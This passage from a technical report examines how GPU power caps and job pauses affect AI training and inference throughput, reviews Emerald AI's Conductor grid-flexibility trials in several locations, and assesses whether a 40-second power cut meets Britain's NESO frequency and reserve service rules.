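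Language-model inference contains both kinds of work. The model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory again. *PowerSlider* reports that prompt processing slows almost in proportion to the clock speed, whereas generation on an A100 slows little until the clock falls from 1,410 to about 810 MHz.

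That holds only while the GPU is answering up to about 128 requests at once. An A100 can do about 156 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Writing answers needs roughly one calculation per byte for each request, so the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time when there are few requests. At 256 requests or more, arithmetic limits the speed, which falls nearly in proportion to the clock. A busy chatbot service can therefore give up less power than a quiet one before it slows down.

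The most detailed data on training come from Emerald AI's own staff. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* reports 131 runs on up to 32 H200s, at power caps from 200 to 700 W. It gives each job a *Power Flexibility Index*, the share of power saved divided by the share of throughput lost, averaged over all the caps. At an index of 2, the percentage loss in throughput is half the percentage cut in power. The last column below uses the index to roughly estimate the throughput lost in a 30% power cut. The true loss is probably smaller, because the average includes much deeper cuts.

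| Job on H200 | Index | Rough throughput loss for a 30% cut in GPU power |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuning | 1.10–1.27 | 24–27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-training | 1.17–1.34 | 22–26% |
| gpt-oss-20b, pre-training | 1.24–1.57 | 19–24% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning | 1.79–2.67 | 11–17% |

The gpt-oss model is a *mixture of experts*, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 3.6 billion out of 21 billion. Llama is a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for each token. Mixture-of-experts jobs do less arithmetic for the data they handle, so they lose less speed when the arithmetic units slow down.

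The good result for fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b may not apply to the London job. Emerald AI's tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, whereas the London job trained all of the model's parameters. That requires much the same calculations as pre-training, so the pre-training index is probably the better guide.

The H200 data also cast doubt on the Phoenix finding that pre-training is more sensitive to caps than fine-tuning. The Phoenix pre-training jobs used MPT models and the fine-tuning jobs used Llama models, so the models could have caused the difference. The H200 tests used the same models for both tasks and showed no clear difference in sensitivity between the tasks for dense models.

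Communication between GPUs also makes a job less sensitive to a cap. When Emerald AI spread gpt-oss-20b's experts over eight GPUs, which then had to exchange data constantly, the pre-training index rose from 1.24 to 1.57 in one software set-up and from 1.35 to 1.43 in another. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that in one pass through a mixture-of-experts layer on eight B300s, the type of chip used in London, sending data to the experts and back took about 4.7 milliseconds, while the experts' calculations took under 4 milliseconds.

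Very low caps can still slow these jobs badly, because computation and communication share a power budget when they run at the same time. In *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025), overlapping the two under a 100 W cap caused slowdowns of up to 100%.

### Where deeper caps stop paying

On the H200, the Vision Transformer loses more throughput for each 100 W reduction as the power cap gets lower. Lowering the cap from 700 to 600 W reduces throughput by 8 percentage points, while lowering it from 400 to 300 W reduces it by 24.

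Much of this is because an H200's memory can draw up to 220 W, and a power cap does not slow it down. A job that uses the memory fully has about 180 W left for the rest of the chip under a 400 W cap, but only 80 W under a 300 W cap. The losses are smaller on the H100, whose slower memory draws at most 120 W. Under a 400 W cap, the H100 pre-trained Llama 3 8B faster than the newer H200, at about 24,900 tokens per second against 22,300.

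A GPU may exceed its power cap when the cap is at its lowest setting. Ujeniya and colleagues capped the H200 at 200 W during their memory test, but it drew about 250 W even at its slowest clock speed. Across 96 GPUs, that excess would total nearly 5 kW.

The drop in speed can also be sudden. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two RTX PRO 6000 cards, which share the Blackwell design of London's chips but use a different type of memory. When the model solved mathematics problems one at a time, it wrote about 48 tokens per second at power caps of 400, 500 and 600 W. At 300 W it was 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W. But when the same server handled four requests per second, it used slightly less energy per token at 300 W than at 400 W. Operators therefore have to find the lowest sensible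 cap for each type of job.

Limiting clock speed may work slightly better than capping power. The clock speed of a power-capped GPU tends to rise and fall around the limit, and *Kareus* (2026) shows mathematically why this wastes energy. If dynamic power grows with the cube of clock speed, a chip that spends half its time at 80% of a given speed and half at 120% uses 12% more dynamic energy than one that runs steadily at that speed, for the same work.

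### One slow GPU can hold back a whole job

Because the GPUs in a synchronised training job wait for the slowest one at every step, the time for one step is roughly:

step time = slowest GPU's computing time + time to exchange results

Suppose eight H200s are training a Vision Transformer and the software caps one of them at 400 W, a cut of 300 W. That GPU falls to 72% of its full speed, and the other seven have to wait for it, so the whole job slows by up to 28%. If the software instead took the 300 W evenly from all eight, each would lose 37.5 W and the job would slow by about 3%. The uneven cap would save some extra power while the seven GPUs waited, but the job would lose far more work.

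GPUs of the same model differ in speed even without caps. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) found that one GPU in a group was slowest in 98% of rounds, and slowest again when the job was repeated. *Lit Silicon* (2025) compared two servers with the same hardware and software. In one, a single GPU was almost always last, while in the other, several GPUs were last at different times.

GPUs under the same power cap can run at different speeds. In the Erlangen tests, one H200's memory consistently drew about 10% more power than the others', leaving less for arithmetic under the same cap. Performance per watt also varied most at caps of 300 W and below. When cutting power deeply, a controller might do better to give all the GPUs in a job the same clock speed rather than the same power cap.

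### What it costs to pause a job

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows how much time and work a large job can lose when it is paused. The company, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, analysed the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200 GPUs in 60 servers.

Each checkpoint was about 20 GB per server, or 1.2 TB in total, which takes about half a minute to save at the cluster's peak write speed of 31–43 GB per second. Reloading took much longer, a median of 31 minutes, or about 250 GPU-hours across 480 GPUs. The job saved a checkpoint every 2 hours 13 minutes, so stopping it at a random moment without saving first would waste another 530 GPU-hours on average.

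Checkpoints grow with the size of the model. Lablup's figures work out to about 12 bytes per parameter, enough for each weight and the two running averages that a typical optimizer keeps for it. At that rate, a checkpoint is about 96 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model and 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter one. The time to save a checkpoint depends just as much on the storage. Kim and colleagues' job on 16 GPUs took up to two minutes to save, longer than Lablup's much larger job.

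Large jobs can also be hard to start. When Lablup's partners first ran their job on 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. Reorganising the files and adjusting the storage cut this to under eight minutes. After later breakdowns, only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts got the job running again. A planned pause on healthy machines should be more reliable, but these results support Mytton's worry that a very large run may not resume cleanly.

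A GPU's idle power depends on whether it still has to be ready for work. Kim and colleagues measured 135 W on an idle B300, about 12% of its rated maximum. Luo and colleagues' two cards together fell to about 150 W, also about 12% of their limit, while the model waited for other programs to finish. *The 1/W Law* (2026) puts an H100's idle power during inference much higher, at 43% of its rated maximum, or about 300 W. Its 430 W figure for the B200 is an estimate that applies the same percentage to the newer chip. If a paused GPU draws 43% of its rated power instead of 12%, the software has to pause many more GPUs to make the same cut.

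### Capping every job compared with pausing some

The H200's Vision Transformer curve allows a direct comparison, because Ujeniya and colleagues found that this job draws the full 700 W, so a lower cap really does save power. Suppose every GPU in a cluster is running it, and a paused GPU draws 86 W, the same 12% share as an idle B300. To bring average power down to *P* watts per GPU by pausing alone, the software can keep this share of the GPUs running:

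share running = (*P* − 86) / (700 − 86)

The table compares the cluster's total throughput under three methods, ignoring the time to save and reload jobs.

| Cut in GPU power | Average power per GPU | Cap every GPU | Pause some, run the rest at full power | Pause some, cap the rest at 400 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 600 W | 92% | 84% | Not needed |
| 29% | 500 W | 84% | 67% | Not needed |
| 43% | 400 W | 72% | 51% | Not needed |
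| 57% | 300 W | 48% | 35% | 49% |
| 71% | 200 W | 24% | 19% | 26% |

For power cuts of up to 43%, capping every GPU preserves much more work than pausing some. This also holds for Llama 3 8B pre-training, where at a 43% cut capping preserves 65% of the work and pausing preserves 51%. Below 400 W, pausing some GPUs is better than capping them all further, but only by one or two percentage points.

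Reloading the paused jobs could easily cancel that gain. In a three-hour event with a 43% cut, a 96-GPU cluster would have to pause 47 GPUs. If reloading took half an hour, pausing would preserve about 43% of the work instead of 51%. Small fine-tuning jobs should reload faster.

Capping every GPU also slows the urgent jobs, which Conductor is supposed to avoid. If half the GPUs run protected jobs at full speed, a 29% cut in power forces the other half down to an average of 300 W each. The cluster then does about 74% of its normal work, compared with 84% if all the jobs share the cut.

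Software can recover some of the loss by cutting more power from the jobs that tolerate cuts best. Emerald AI simulated this with its H200 curves and a realistic mix of jobs. For a 30% power cut, using estimates of each job's flexibility closed 63% of the gap between equal sharing and a perfect allocation. The simulation used the same curves the company had used to measure flexibility, so the method still needs testing on new jobs.

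### What bench tests leave out

Bench tests measure GPUs running under steady conditions. In Emerald AI's tests, each cap was in place before the job started, each run lasted 30 minutes, and the averages excluded checkpoints. In London, caps had to change while jobs were running, and one event lasted ten hours.

Most of these tests also measured only the GPUs' own power. At the power levels Kim and colleagues measured, London's GPUs would have drawn about 95 kW of the cluster's 130 kW. If the other equipment's draw stayed constant, cutting the cluster's power by 30% meant cutting GPU power by 41%, and a 40% cut meant 55%. If all the GPUs were capped equally and followed the H200's Vision Transformer curve, throughput would fall by 27% for the 30% cut and 48% for the 40% cut. London's chips and jobs may have behaved differently, but going from a 30% cut to a 40% cut probably reduced throughput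 substantially. The extra loss would be even larger on Luo and colleagues' server, where the GPUs accounted for only 55–59% of the power.

A curve for one job also doesn't show what happens when different jobs arrive at random. *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation* (Acun, Hankendi and colleagues, 2026) combined bench tests with a simulation of 1,000 servers. Ayse Coskun, a co-author, also works with Emerald AI. The P100 GPUs they tested are several generations old. At minimum power, these GPUs trained models about four times more slowly and ran inference six to ten times more slowly. In the simulation, inference jobs were so short that the software could save power by leaving servers idle between them. Training jobs ran too long for that, so the software relied mainly on power caps.

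The simulated data centres could cut their power by up to 20% in an emergency and still meet their customers' deadlines, but those deadlines were generous. They allowed a job to take four to six times its minimum time, including queueing, depending on the type of job, and one job in ten could take even longer. Even Phoenix's Flex 3 tier was stricter, with a 50% limit on lost throughput.

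## Trials and deployments of the same software elsewhere

By March 2026, Emerald AI had tested Conductor at five commercial data centres. In Phoenix, Arizona, a cluster held 25% power reductions for three hours. A test in Virginia and Chicago measured how quickly a language model answered requests while power was reduced, which the London trial did not. A trial near Portland, Oregon, repeated the reductions on three consecutive days. Aurora, a much larger 96 MW data centre in Virginia, was due to open in 2026, but by early December none of its partners seems to have announced that it was running.

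### Planned cuts in Phoenix

The Phoenix cluster had 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre. The GPUs could draw about 102 kW at their typical maximum of 400 W each, so a 25% cut saved at most 26 kW.

Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, set the requirements for the power reductions. Colangelo and colleagues used demand forecasts to identify each utility's coming peak, on 1 and 3 May 2025. Each time, the cluster had to lower its power over 15 minutes, stay 25% below its average load for three hours, and raise it again over another 15 minutes. It met these requirements on both days. The utilities required the gradual reduction, although NVIDIA writes in its case study that the cluster cut its power "immediately".

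On 1 May, the software paused some jobs and moved others to fewer GPUs, without using power caps. On 3 May, when Salt River Project's demand peaked at 6 p.m., it combined caps with pauses. The software can therefore cut power by 25% without caps if it has 15 minutes to save and stop jobs.

The researchers also replayed an emergency from August 2020, when a power plant failed during a heatwave and California's grid operator called for reductions in demand. The cluster cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%. This was the Phoenix test most like London's emergency test, but Colangelo and colleagues give no reaction time, and their chart shows five-minute averages, which are too coarse to time a response in seconds.

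The team ran 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours, with 212 jobs in all. Colangelo and colleagues report that every experiment achieved the required power reduction and that no job lost more throughput than its flexibility tier allowed.

The 212 jobs were probably repeated runs of the same 26. The researchers had four fixed sets of jobs, three with six jobs and one with eight. Running the six-job sets a total of 26 times and the eight-job set seven times would give exactly 212. The repeats let the team compare different ways of sharing out the slowdown. They are good evidence that the software worked reliably on those jobs, but weaker evidence about how it would handle new ones.

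Emerald AI had also profiled every job beforehand, but its predictions of cluster power still had a root-mean-square error of 4.52% of average power, nearly a fifth of the size of the 25% cut. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses.

The Phoenix trial is still the best documented, with a chart of how the jobs in each tier performed. *Nature Energy* published the results in 2026. The software did not alter real-time inference, so the researchers proposed moving that work to other data centres, which they tried next.

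### Moving requests from Virginia to Chicago

For this test, Williams and colleagues used two identical Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each had 80 H100 GPUs and drew about 60 kW. Both ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion parameters that fits on a single GPU. A load-balancing program sent each incoming request to one of the clusters based on how long they were taking to answer.

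The researchers then limited every GPU in Ashburn to 375 W, just over half its rated maximum of 700 W. They lowered the power over 15 minutes and held the limit for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, the load balancer sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Chicago's increase in tokens per second roughly offset Ashburn's decrease.

In Ashburn, the average time to first token (how long a user waits for an answer to begin) rose by about 30 milliseconds, which few people would notice in a chat. In Chicago, the wait rose briefly when the extra requests arrived, then fell once the software brought more GPUs into use.

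This is the best evidence that Emerald AI's approach can work for live services, but the requests came from NVIDIA's AIPerf benchmarking tool. Williams and colleagues call them "live inference traffic" in their introduction. They report only the average delay, which would rise by the same 30 milliseconds if one request in a hundred started three seconds later and the rest started as quickly as usual. They also monitored the time to complete each answer but report no figure for it.

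Only 10% of Ashburn's requests moved, according to Williams and colleagues. In the Erlangen bench tests, an H100 running inference on a smaller model kept about 84% of its speed at 400 W and 67% at 300 W, which suggests a loss of roughly 20% at 375 W. The shift may have been smaller than that because the Ashburn GPUs had spare capacity before the cut, or because the larger model was less sensitive to the cap. The written account doesn't give Ashburn's drop in power, so the net saving across the two cities is unknown.

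Shifting requests to another site also requires free GPUs there. Chicago had them, but a cloud company that rents out all its GPUs would have to slow another customer's work or keep some machines in reserve. A model that needs many GPUs at once would be harder to move at short notice than one that fits on a single GPU.

Conductor had a fairly simple task in this test. The testers chose the cap, and an ordinary open-source load balancer moved the requests after detecting that Ashburn had slowed. Unlike in London, Conductor did not have to decide which of several competing jobs to protect.

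### Longer events near Portland

The fullest account of the Oregon trial is a March 2026 press release by Emerald AI. The trial took place in Hillsboro, near Portland, on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell Ultra systems, which combine GPUs of the generation used in London with NVIDIA's own CPUs. The local utility, Portland General Electric, sent four kinds of order:

- a 20% cut during freezing rain, when electric heating raises demand;
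- cuts of at least 25% for more than six hours on three consecutive days, based on the record heatwave of June 2021;
- a response to an emergency lasting 24 hours, with no published depth;
- reductions that followed real electricity prices from California's grid operator.

The three-day test examines whether postponed work piles up under repeated orders to cut power, which the London trial left open. If computing fell in proportion to power, the cluster would lose 4.5 hours of full output over three six-hour cuts of 25%, and it could make this up overnight only if some GPUs were free. The 24-hour event is harder for flexible jobs because it leaves no night without cuts to catch up.

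Emerald AI reports that the system "could meet" the requested power and ramp targets. The release gives no throughput figures, so it is unclear what happened to the postponed jobs. It also omits the number of GPUs, their power in kilowatts and their response times, so outsiders cannot check Emerald AI's claim that the trial is the largest it has run with NVIDIA.

The fifth trial seems to be a separate one in Chicago, which NVIDIA lists alongside Virginia. The companies have published little about it.

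### What London added

| | Phoenix | Virginia–Chicago | London | Portland area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 256 A100 | 80 H100 at each site | 96 Blackwell Ultra | Grace Blackwell Ultra, number unpublished |
| Power | Up to about 102 kW for GPUs | 60 kW at each site | 130 kW | Unpublished |
| Notice | Peaks forecast in advance | Cut planned by the testers | None to several minutes | Unpublished |
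| Depth | 25% | GPUs capped at 375 W | 10–40% | 20% to over 25% |
| Speed | 15-minute ramp | 15-minute ramp | 30% in 30–40 seconds | Unpublished |
| Longest published hold | 3 hours | 3 hours | Over 10 hours | 24 hours |
| Jobs | Training, fine-tuning, inference | Simulated live requests | Fine-tuning, some batch inference | "Production-grade", types unpublished |
| Measurements | GPU power, job throughput | GPU and rack power, throughput, response time | GPU and rack power, job throughput | No data published |

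The London trial's clearest advance over Phoenix was speed. The Phoenix cluster lowered its power by less than two percentage points a minute. London's 30% cut within 40 seconds is a rate of at least 45 points a minute, about 27 times as fast. The London orders could also arrive without notice.

The London trial also set its power target for the whole rack instead of the GPUs. The Virginia–Chicago team had also compared GPU readings with rack data, but it tested only a fixed power cap on each GPU.

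The National Grid trial also added repeated surprise orders and a carbon signal to the planned peaks and staged emergency tested in Phoenix. As in the earlier Chicago trial, the software had no advance information about its jobs.

### Aurora has yet to show results

Aurora, in Manassas, Virginia, is meant to be the first test on the scale of a commercial data centre. NVIDIA calls it the AI Factory Research Center. The partners include Emerald AI, EPRI, the property company Digital Realty and the grid operator PJM. When they announced the project in October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that EPRI would test whether the site could reduce its power while keeping critical training and inference running. Varun Sivaram said PJM's involvement would help ensure that the site's behaviour "meets the needs of the grid".

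The partners have repeatedly given 2026 as Aurora's opening year. Sivaram wrote in June, in *Is AI the energy technology the world has been waiting for?*, that the site would come online "later in 2026". EPRI plans to run its tests there in late 2026, with nearly 100 MW of flexible load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review published in October, still describes Aurora as a facility "intended to validate" flexibility across a whole campus.

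As of early December 2026, there is no public report that Aurora has opened or that it has cut its power in a test or a real grid event. It may have started running without an announcement, since companies often bring data centres into service in stages. But for now, its 96 MW should be counted as planned capacity, not as evidence that Conductor works at that size.

### A utility programme in Santa Clara

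Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, California, is closer to everyday use of the software. Sivaram wrote in June 2026 that the utility had launched a programme in which Emerald AI manages flexibility for major data centres. Customers can get more capacity than the utility could otherwise offer in return for cutting their power use when asked.

NVIDIA describes starting smaller, with a pilot at one of its own data centres in Santa Clara. This avoids some of the conflicts a shared cloud would face.

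According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, the pilot lets the utility see the data centre's load live and send it instructions. The London partners had a web form for sending orders, but a utility that relies on a data centre every day also needs to know how much power the centre is drawing and how much it could cut. Knowledge Hub Media's *Can Flexible Data Centers Fix the AI Energy Crisis?* reports that the site will reduce consumption during critical hours in response to the utility's signals.

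The Santa Clara programme shows that a utility is willing to try the software under a real supply arrangement, but there are no published operating results yet. The companies have not disclosed how many megawatts are in the programme, how much extra capacity any customer has received, or whether the utility has called for a cut in power use.

Rules may be the main obstacle to deployment elsewhere. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines. The same month, the US federal energy regulator told regional grid operators to examine new connection options for large, flexible users. In September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to persuade American regulators and utilities to connect flexible data centres faster. *Tech giants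 launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) puts its membership at 20, including National Grid, while *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) puts it at 18.

Sivaram told Harder that data centres should qualify for faster connections only if their ability to cut power is "verifiable and enforceable". The London trial's compliance score is not verifiable, because the rule and data behind it are unpublished.

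Money is a smaller obstacle for Emerald AI than it was at the time of the London trial. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) lists Siemens, GE Vernova and RWE among the investors in Emerald AI's $150 million funding round of August 2026. Siemens and GE Vernova make power equipment and RWE generates electricity, so they could help bring the software into larger sites, although their investment does not show that it works there.

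### From three racks to a whole site

Aurora would draw about 740 times as much power as the London cluster. A 30% cut would be 29 MW at Aurora, compared with 39 kW in London. In their white paper, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius argue that the same control logic can scale up, but they expect additional difficulties, particularly with cooling.

Running more jobs could make one part of the task easier, because random changes in the power use of independent jobs partly cancel out. As a share of total power, these fluctuations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of jobs, so they would be about 27 times smaller with 740 times as many similar jobs.

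A site that runs a few very large jobs would not have this advantage. A training run that used half of Aurora's 96 MW would occupy about 35,000 GPUs, ignoring cooling and assuming the same power per GPU as in London. If all of those GPUs stopped computing together to save a checkpoint, each would draw about 800 W less, and the site's power would fall by 28 MW, almost as much as a 30% cut, without any order from the grid. The power would rise just as suddenly when the job resumed, and Conductor would have to keep it from exceeding a limit.

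### Cooling has to follow the chips

Aurora is due to use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, which Emerald AI had not used in any of its five published trials. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* that NVIDIA's newer rack design for these chips supports up to 250 kW per rack. The London cluster's three racks drew an average of 43 kW each, so one of the newer racks could draw nearly twice as much as the whole cluster.

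These racks need liquid cooling. For water, the heat carried away is roughly:

heat in kW = 4.2 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

A 250 kW rack needs about 6 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C on its way through. Cutting the rack's power by 30% lowers its heat to 175 kW, so the pumps can slow by 30%, which also saves some electricity. If the GPUs return to full power at the end of the event before the pumps speed up, the water warms by about 14 °C instead of 10 °C, and the chips may overheat and slow down.

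The operator can avoid this by running the pumps at full speed throughout, but must then cut computing power more deeply to compensate. If cooling and losses take a steady sixth of a site's power, a 30% cut overall requires a 36% cut in computing power. A site's controller therefore has to account for how quickly the cooling can change, as well as how each job responds to a power cap.

The white paper states that Conductor can take cooling limits into account, but none of the published trials tested this. EPRI's programme will look separately at flexibility in cooling at some of its ten demonstration sites, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*.

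### Transformers, batteries and the site's meter

Electricity reaches the racks of a large site through many transformers, backup supplies and cables, each with its own limit. If an operator uses flexibility to install more GPUs than this equipment can supply at full power, it must keep every section within its limit, even when the whole site is below the grid's limit. Conductor would then have to consider where a job runs before resuming it. Williams and colleagues agree that large sites need coordinated control of computing, cooling and power equipment.

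Power equipment can also react to a grid fault before any job software does. In July 2024, a fault on one transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 1.5 GW of data centre load to disconnect within seconds. That is nearly 16 times the full power of Aurora, which is in the same part of the state. A data centre's power supplies and protective switches determine whether it stays connected through such a fault, and Conductor did not control them in any published trial.

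A battery could cover the software's reaction time. If Aurora took 40 seconds to shed 29 MW at a steady rate, a battery could make the drop in grid demand immediate by supplying only about 160 kWh, though its output would have to start at 29 MW. Using a battery instead of the software for three hours would take about 86 MWh, some 540 times as much.

*Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists batteries, nearby generators and shifting computing work as ways for a data centre to draw less from the grid. DIGITIMES also reported in March that companies planning flexible sites want to pair them with new power generation. NVIDIA is preparing for sites that combine these tools. In October 2026, it set technical requirements for batteries and liquid cooling in AI data centres, according to *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent,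 2026).

At Aurora, the meter at the grid connection could measure a reduction in power without the rack model that Emerald AI needed in London. But if the site has batteries or generators, the meter alone cannot show how much of the reduction came from slowing jobs. Comparing Aurora with London would require EPRI to publish separate readings for the computing equipment, along with how much work the jobs lost.

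## Whether the response meets the grid's needs

A 30% power cut within 40 seconds is fast enough for Britain's reserve services, which allow between one and 15 minutes. It is too slow for the services that stop the grid's frequency from falling in the first seconds after a fault. In the August 2019 blackout, which the trial's emergency test re-enacted, a cut that took 40 seconds would have come too late for the first fall in frequency. It could have helped before the second fall, which cut off about 1.1 million customers, but only if the order had gone out almost immediately.

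### What NESO buys

Britain's grid runs at 50 Hz when supply and demand match. If a large power station fails, the frequency drops within seconds. After a fault, the frequency must stay above 49.2 Hz and return to 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds (NESO, *Response Reform May Webinar*, 2025).

NESO pays for two types of help. *Response* starts automatically when a provider's own equipment measures a change in frequency, and *reserve* starts when NESO's control room sends an instruction. A large electricity user can provide either by drawing less power.

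| Service | Type | Full delivery within | Must last | Was London fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment | Response | 1 second | 15 minutes | No |
| Dynamic Moderation | Response | 1 second | 30 minutes | No |
| Dynamic Regulation | Response | 10 seconds | 60 minutes | No |
| Static Firm Frequency Response | Response | 30 seconds | 30 minutes | Borderline |
| Quick Reserve | Reserve | 1 minute | 30 minutes | Yes for 30%, doubtful for 40% |
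| Slow Reserve | Reserve | 15 minutes | 2 hours or more | Yes |

NESO's *Response Services Service Terms* (2026), in force since 31 July, sets out the rules for the three dynamic services. Dynamic Containment deals with large faults. Its providers must start responding within half a second, deliver 5% of their contracted power when the frequency reaches 49.8 Hz, and deliver all of it at 49.5 Hz.

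The service also requires precision. NESO starts reducing payment when a provider is off by more than 3% of the contracted amount, and pays nothing at 7%. For a 39 kW contract, 3% is about 1.2 kW, roughly the power of one busy GPU. A 16-GPU job that stopped to save a checkpoint would change the London cluster's power by about ten times that amount.

Dynamic Regulation is less strict. It allows ten seconds to reach full delivery, and the payment falls to zero only when the error exceeds 25%. Power caps might be fast enough, since Emerald AI has reported following an American signal that changed every four seconds. But the cluster would have to respond to frequency automatically, and in London it followed instructions entered in a web form.

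*Static Firm Frequency Response* is simpler because the provider makes one fixed change in power when the frequency falls to 49.7 Hz. NESO's web page *Static Firm Frequency Response (SFFR)*, which predates the latest rule changes, gives the time limit for this change as 30 seconds. The new *Static FFR Service Terms* (2026) took effect on 31 July, after Ofgem approved all of NESO's proposed changes.

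The 30% power cuts in the London trial took 30 to 40 seconds, so they might have narrowly missed the 30-second limit. A data centre could meet the limit by offering a smaller cut. If power fell steadily by 30% over 40 seconds, it would be down by about 22% after 30 seconds, so the operator could safely sell a 20% cut.

### Quick Reserve is the closest match

NESO's *Quick Reserve (Phase 2) Guidance Document* (2026) describes a service that control-room engineers use for sudden imbalances, such as those caused by a sharp change in wind output. It also lists TV pickup as a use, so the football replay imitated a job that NESO pays for. Providers get no notice and must deliver in full within one minute.

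NESO checks the power at the one-minute mark and withholds the availability payment if a provider has delivered less than 95% or more than 120% of the instructed amount. The London cluster's 30% cut would pass this check. The 40% cut took 60 to 80 seconds. If power fell at a steady rate over 70 seconds, the cut would have reached 34% after one minute, which is 86% of the instructed amount and below the 95% minimum. A sensible operator would therefore sell a 30% cut and keep the remaining capacity as a margin.

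A cluster can also cut its power too far, which is why the 120% limit matters. With a 39 kW contract and a 130 kW baseline, the cluster would have to stay between about 83 and 93 kW. NESO checks the power at the one-minute mark and the total energy over each half-hour. If a job spent two minutes saving a checkpoint and lowered the cluster's power by a further 13 kW, the average cut over the half-hour would rise only from 39 to about 40 kW, well within the limit. The same dip at the one-minute mark would take the cut to 52 kW, or 133% of the contract, and fail the check.

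Returning to normal power use could be harder than reducing it. When an instruction ends, the provider has one minute to return to its baseline, and it must be ready for another instruction three minutes later. Conductor can lift a power cap at once, but a paused job has to reload before its GPUs draw full power again, a process that took half an hour on Lablup's large cluster. Caps therefore suit Quick Reserve much better than pauses. The white paper's example ramp allows five minutes for the return, which would be too slow. The partners have not published how long the London cluster took.

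Providers must also declare their expected power an hour before each half-hour period, and NESO measures the cut from that figure. The London cluster's draw depended on jobs a scheduler chose at random. If its operator had declared 130 kW and the cluster was drawing 117 kW, a cut of 26 kW would have counted as 39 kW. If it was drawing 140 kW, it would have had to cut 49 kW to be credited with the same 39 kW.

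Modo Energy (2024), which analyses energy markets, expected only batteries and pumped hydroelectric storage to be fast enough for Quick Reserve. The London result suggests that GPU clusters could be fast enough too, at least for moderate cuts in power.

### Slow Reserve needs a gentler ramp

Slow Reserve replaced an older service called Short Term Operating Reserve on 31 March 2026. According to NESO's *Slow Reserve Webinar* (2026), a provider must deliver in full within 15 minutes and sustain it for the whole contracted window, which lasts at least two hours. The London cluster held cuts of 30% and 35% for two to three hours, so a two-hour window looks realistic, though a longer one would probably need a shallower cut.

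The cluster cut power too fast for this service. NESO limits the change in power to 100% of the contracted amount per minute, and the cluster shed 39 kW in 40 seconds, a rate of 150% per minute. This is easy to fix, because the grid's order can include a ramp, and the Phoenix cluster took 15 minutes to make its cuts.

### Size and proof of delivery

All these services have a minimum size of 1 MW. The London cluster's 30% cut was 39 kW, so it would take about 26 such clusters, or 2,500 GPUs, to qualify, which is small for a commercial AI data centre. Operators can also combine smaller sites, although for reserve, the sites have to be in the same part of the network.

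The London trial was further from meeting the metering rules. Dynamic Containment requires 20 power readings a second, with an error of no more than 1%. Quick Reserve requires one a second, which must reach NESO within five seconds. Slow Reserve requires one every 15 seconds. Nebius's rack meters were too slow even for Slow Reserve, and the faster GPU readings did not cover the rest of the equipment. A commercial site could solve this with a faster meter at its grid connection.

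NESO also requires an independent technical expert to test a provider's equipment and issue a certificate before the provider can sell a response service. The provider must agree to let NESO publish its power readings under the provider's name. In the London trial, Emerald AI judged its own compliance, and the readings remain unpublished. If a data centre using Conductor joined one of these services, outsiders could check its performance second by second.

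### The comparison with batteries

The white paper calls the 40-second cut "a reflex speed comparable to industrial battery storage", but the fastest batteries respond about 40 times faster. In *A milestone moment*, Relton recalls that a cable importing 1,000 MW tripped less than a day after the Dynamic Containment service began. The 139 MW of batteries then taking part responded in under a second.

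When Britain lost Viking Link, a power cable to Denmark, the grid's frequency fell to its lowest point, 49.65 Hz, within about four seconds and then began to climb, according to EDF Energy. A GPU cluster that started cutting its power at the moment of the fault and took 40 seconds to finish would have made only about a tenth of its cut in those four seconds.

Williams and colleagues are more careful in their later paper, where they write that the speed is comparable to "some reserve, emergency demand response, and other fast grid support programs". NESO's rules support this comparison.

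The white paper also argues that a cluster can outlast a battery, which typically runs for two to four hours. But that is the running time at full power, and a battery lasts longer if it discharges more slowly. The London cluster's longest published test was a 13 kW cut for just over ten hours. A battery rated at 52 kW, enough to match the cluster's largest cut, could supply 13 kW for 16 hours if it had four hours of storage (208 kWh), or for eight hours if it had two.

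The cluster's advantage over a battery in a long event is that it can keep its power low for as long as customers accept the delay. A battery can run out and have to recharge, possibly while the grid is still short of power.

### Would a 40-second cut have helped in 2019?

Britain's grid was operating normally until 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, according to the *ESO Final Technical Report to Ofgem* by National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor. Lightning then struck a transmission line north of London, and within a second the Hornsea offshore wind farm and part of the Little Barford gas power station failed. Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries and the blackout* reproduces the official timings for that second.

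The last column of the table adds a hypothetical group of GPU clusters that receives an order at the moment of the strike and cuts its power steadily by 30% over 40 seconds.

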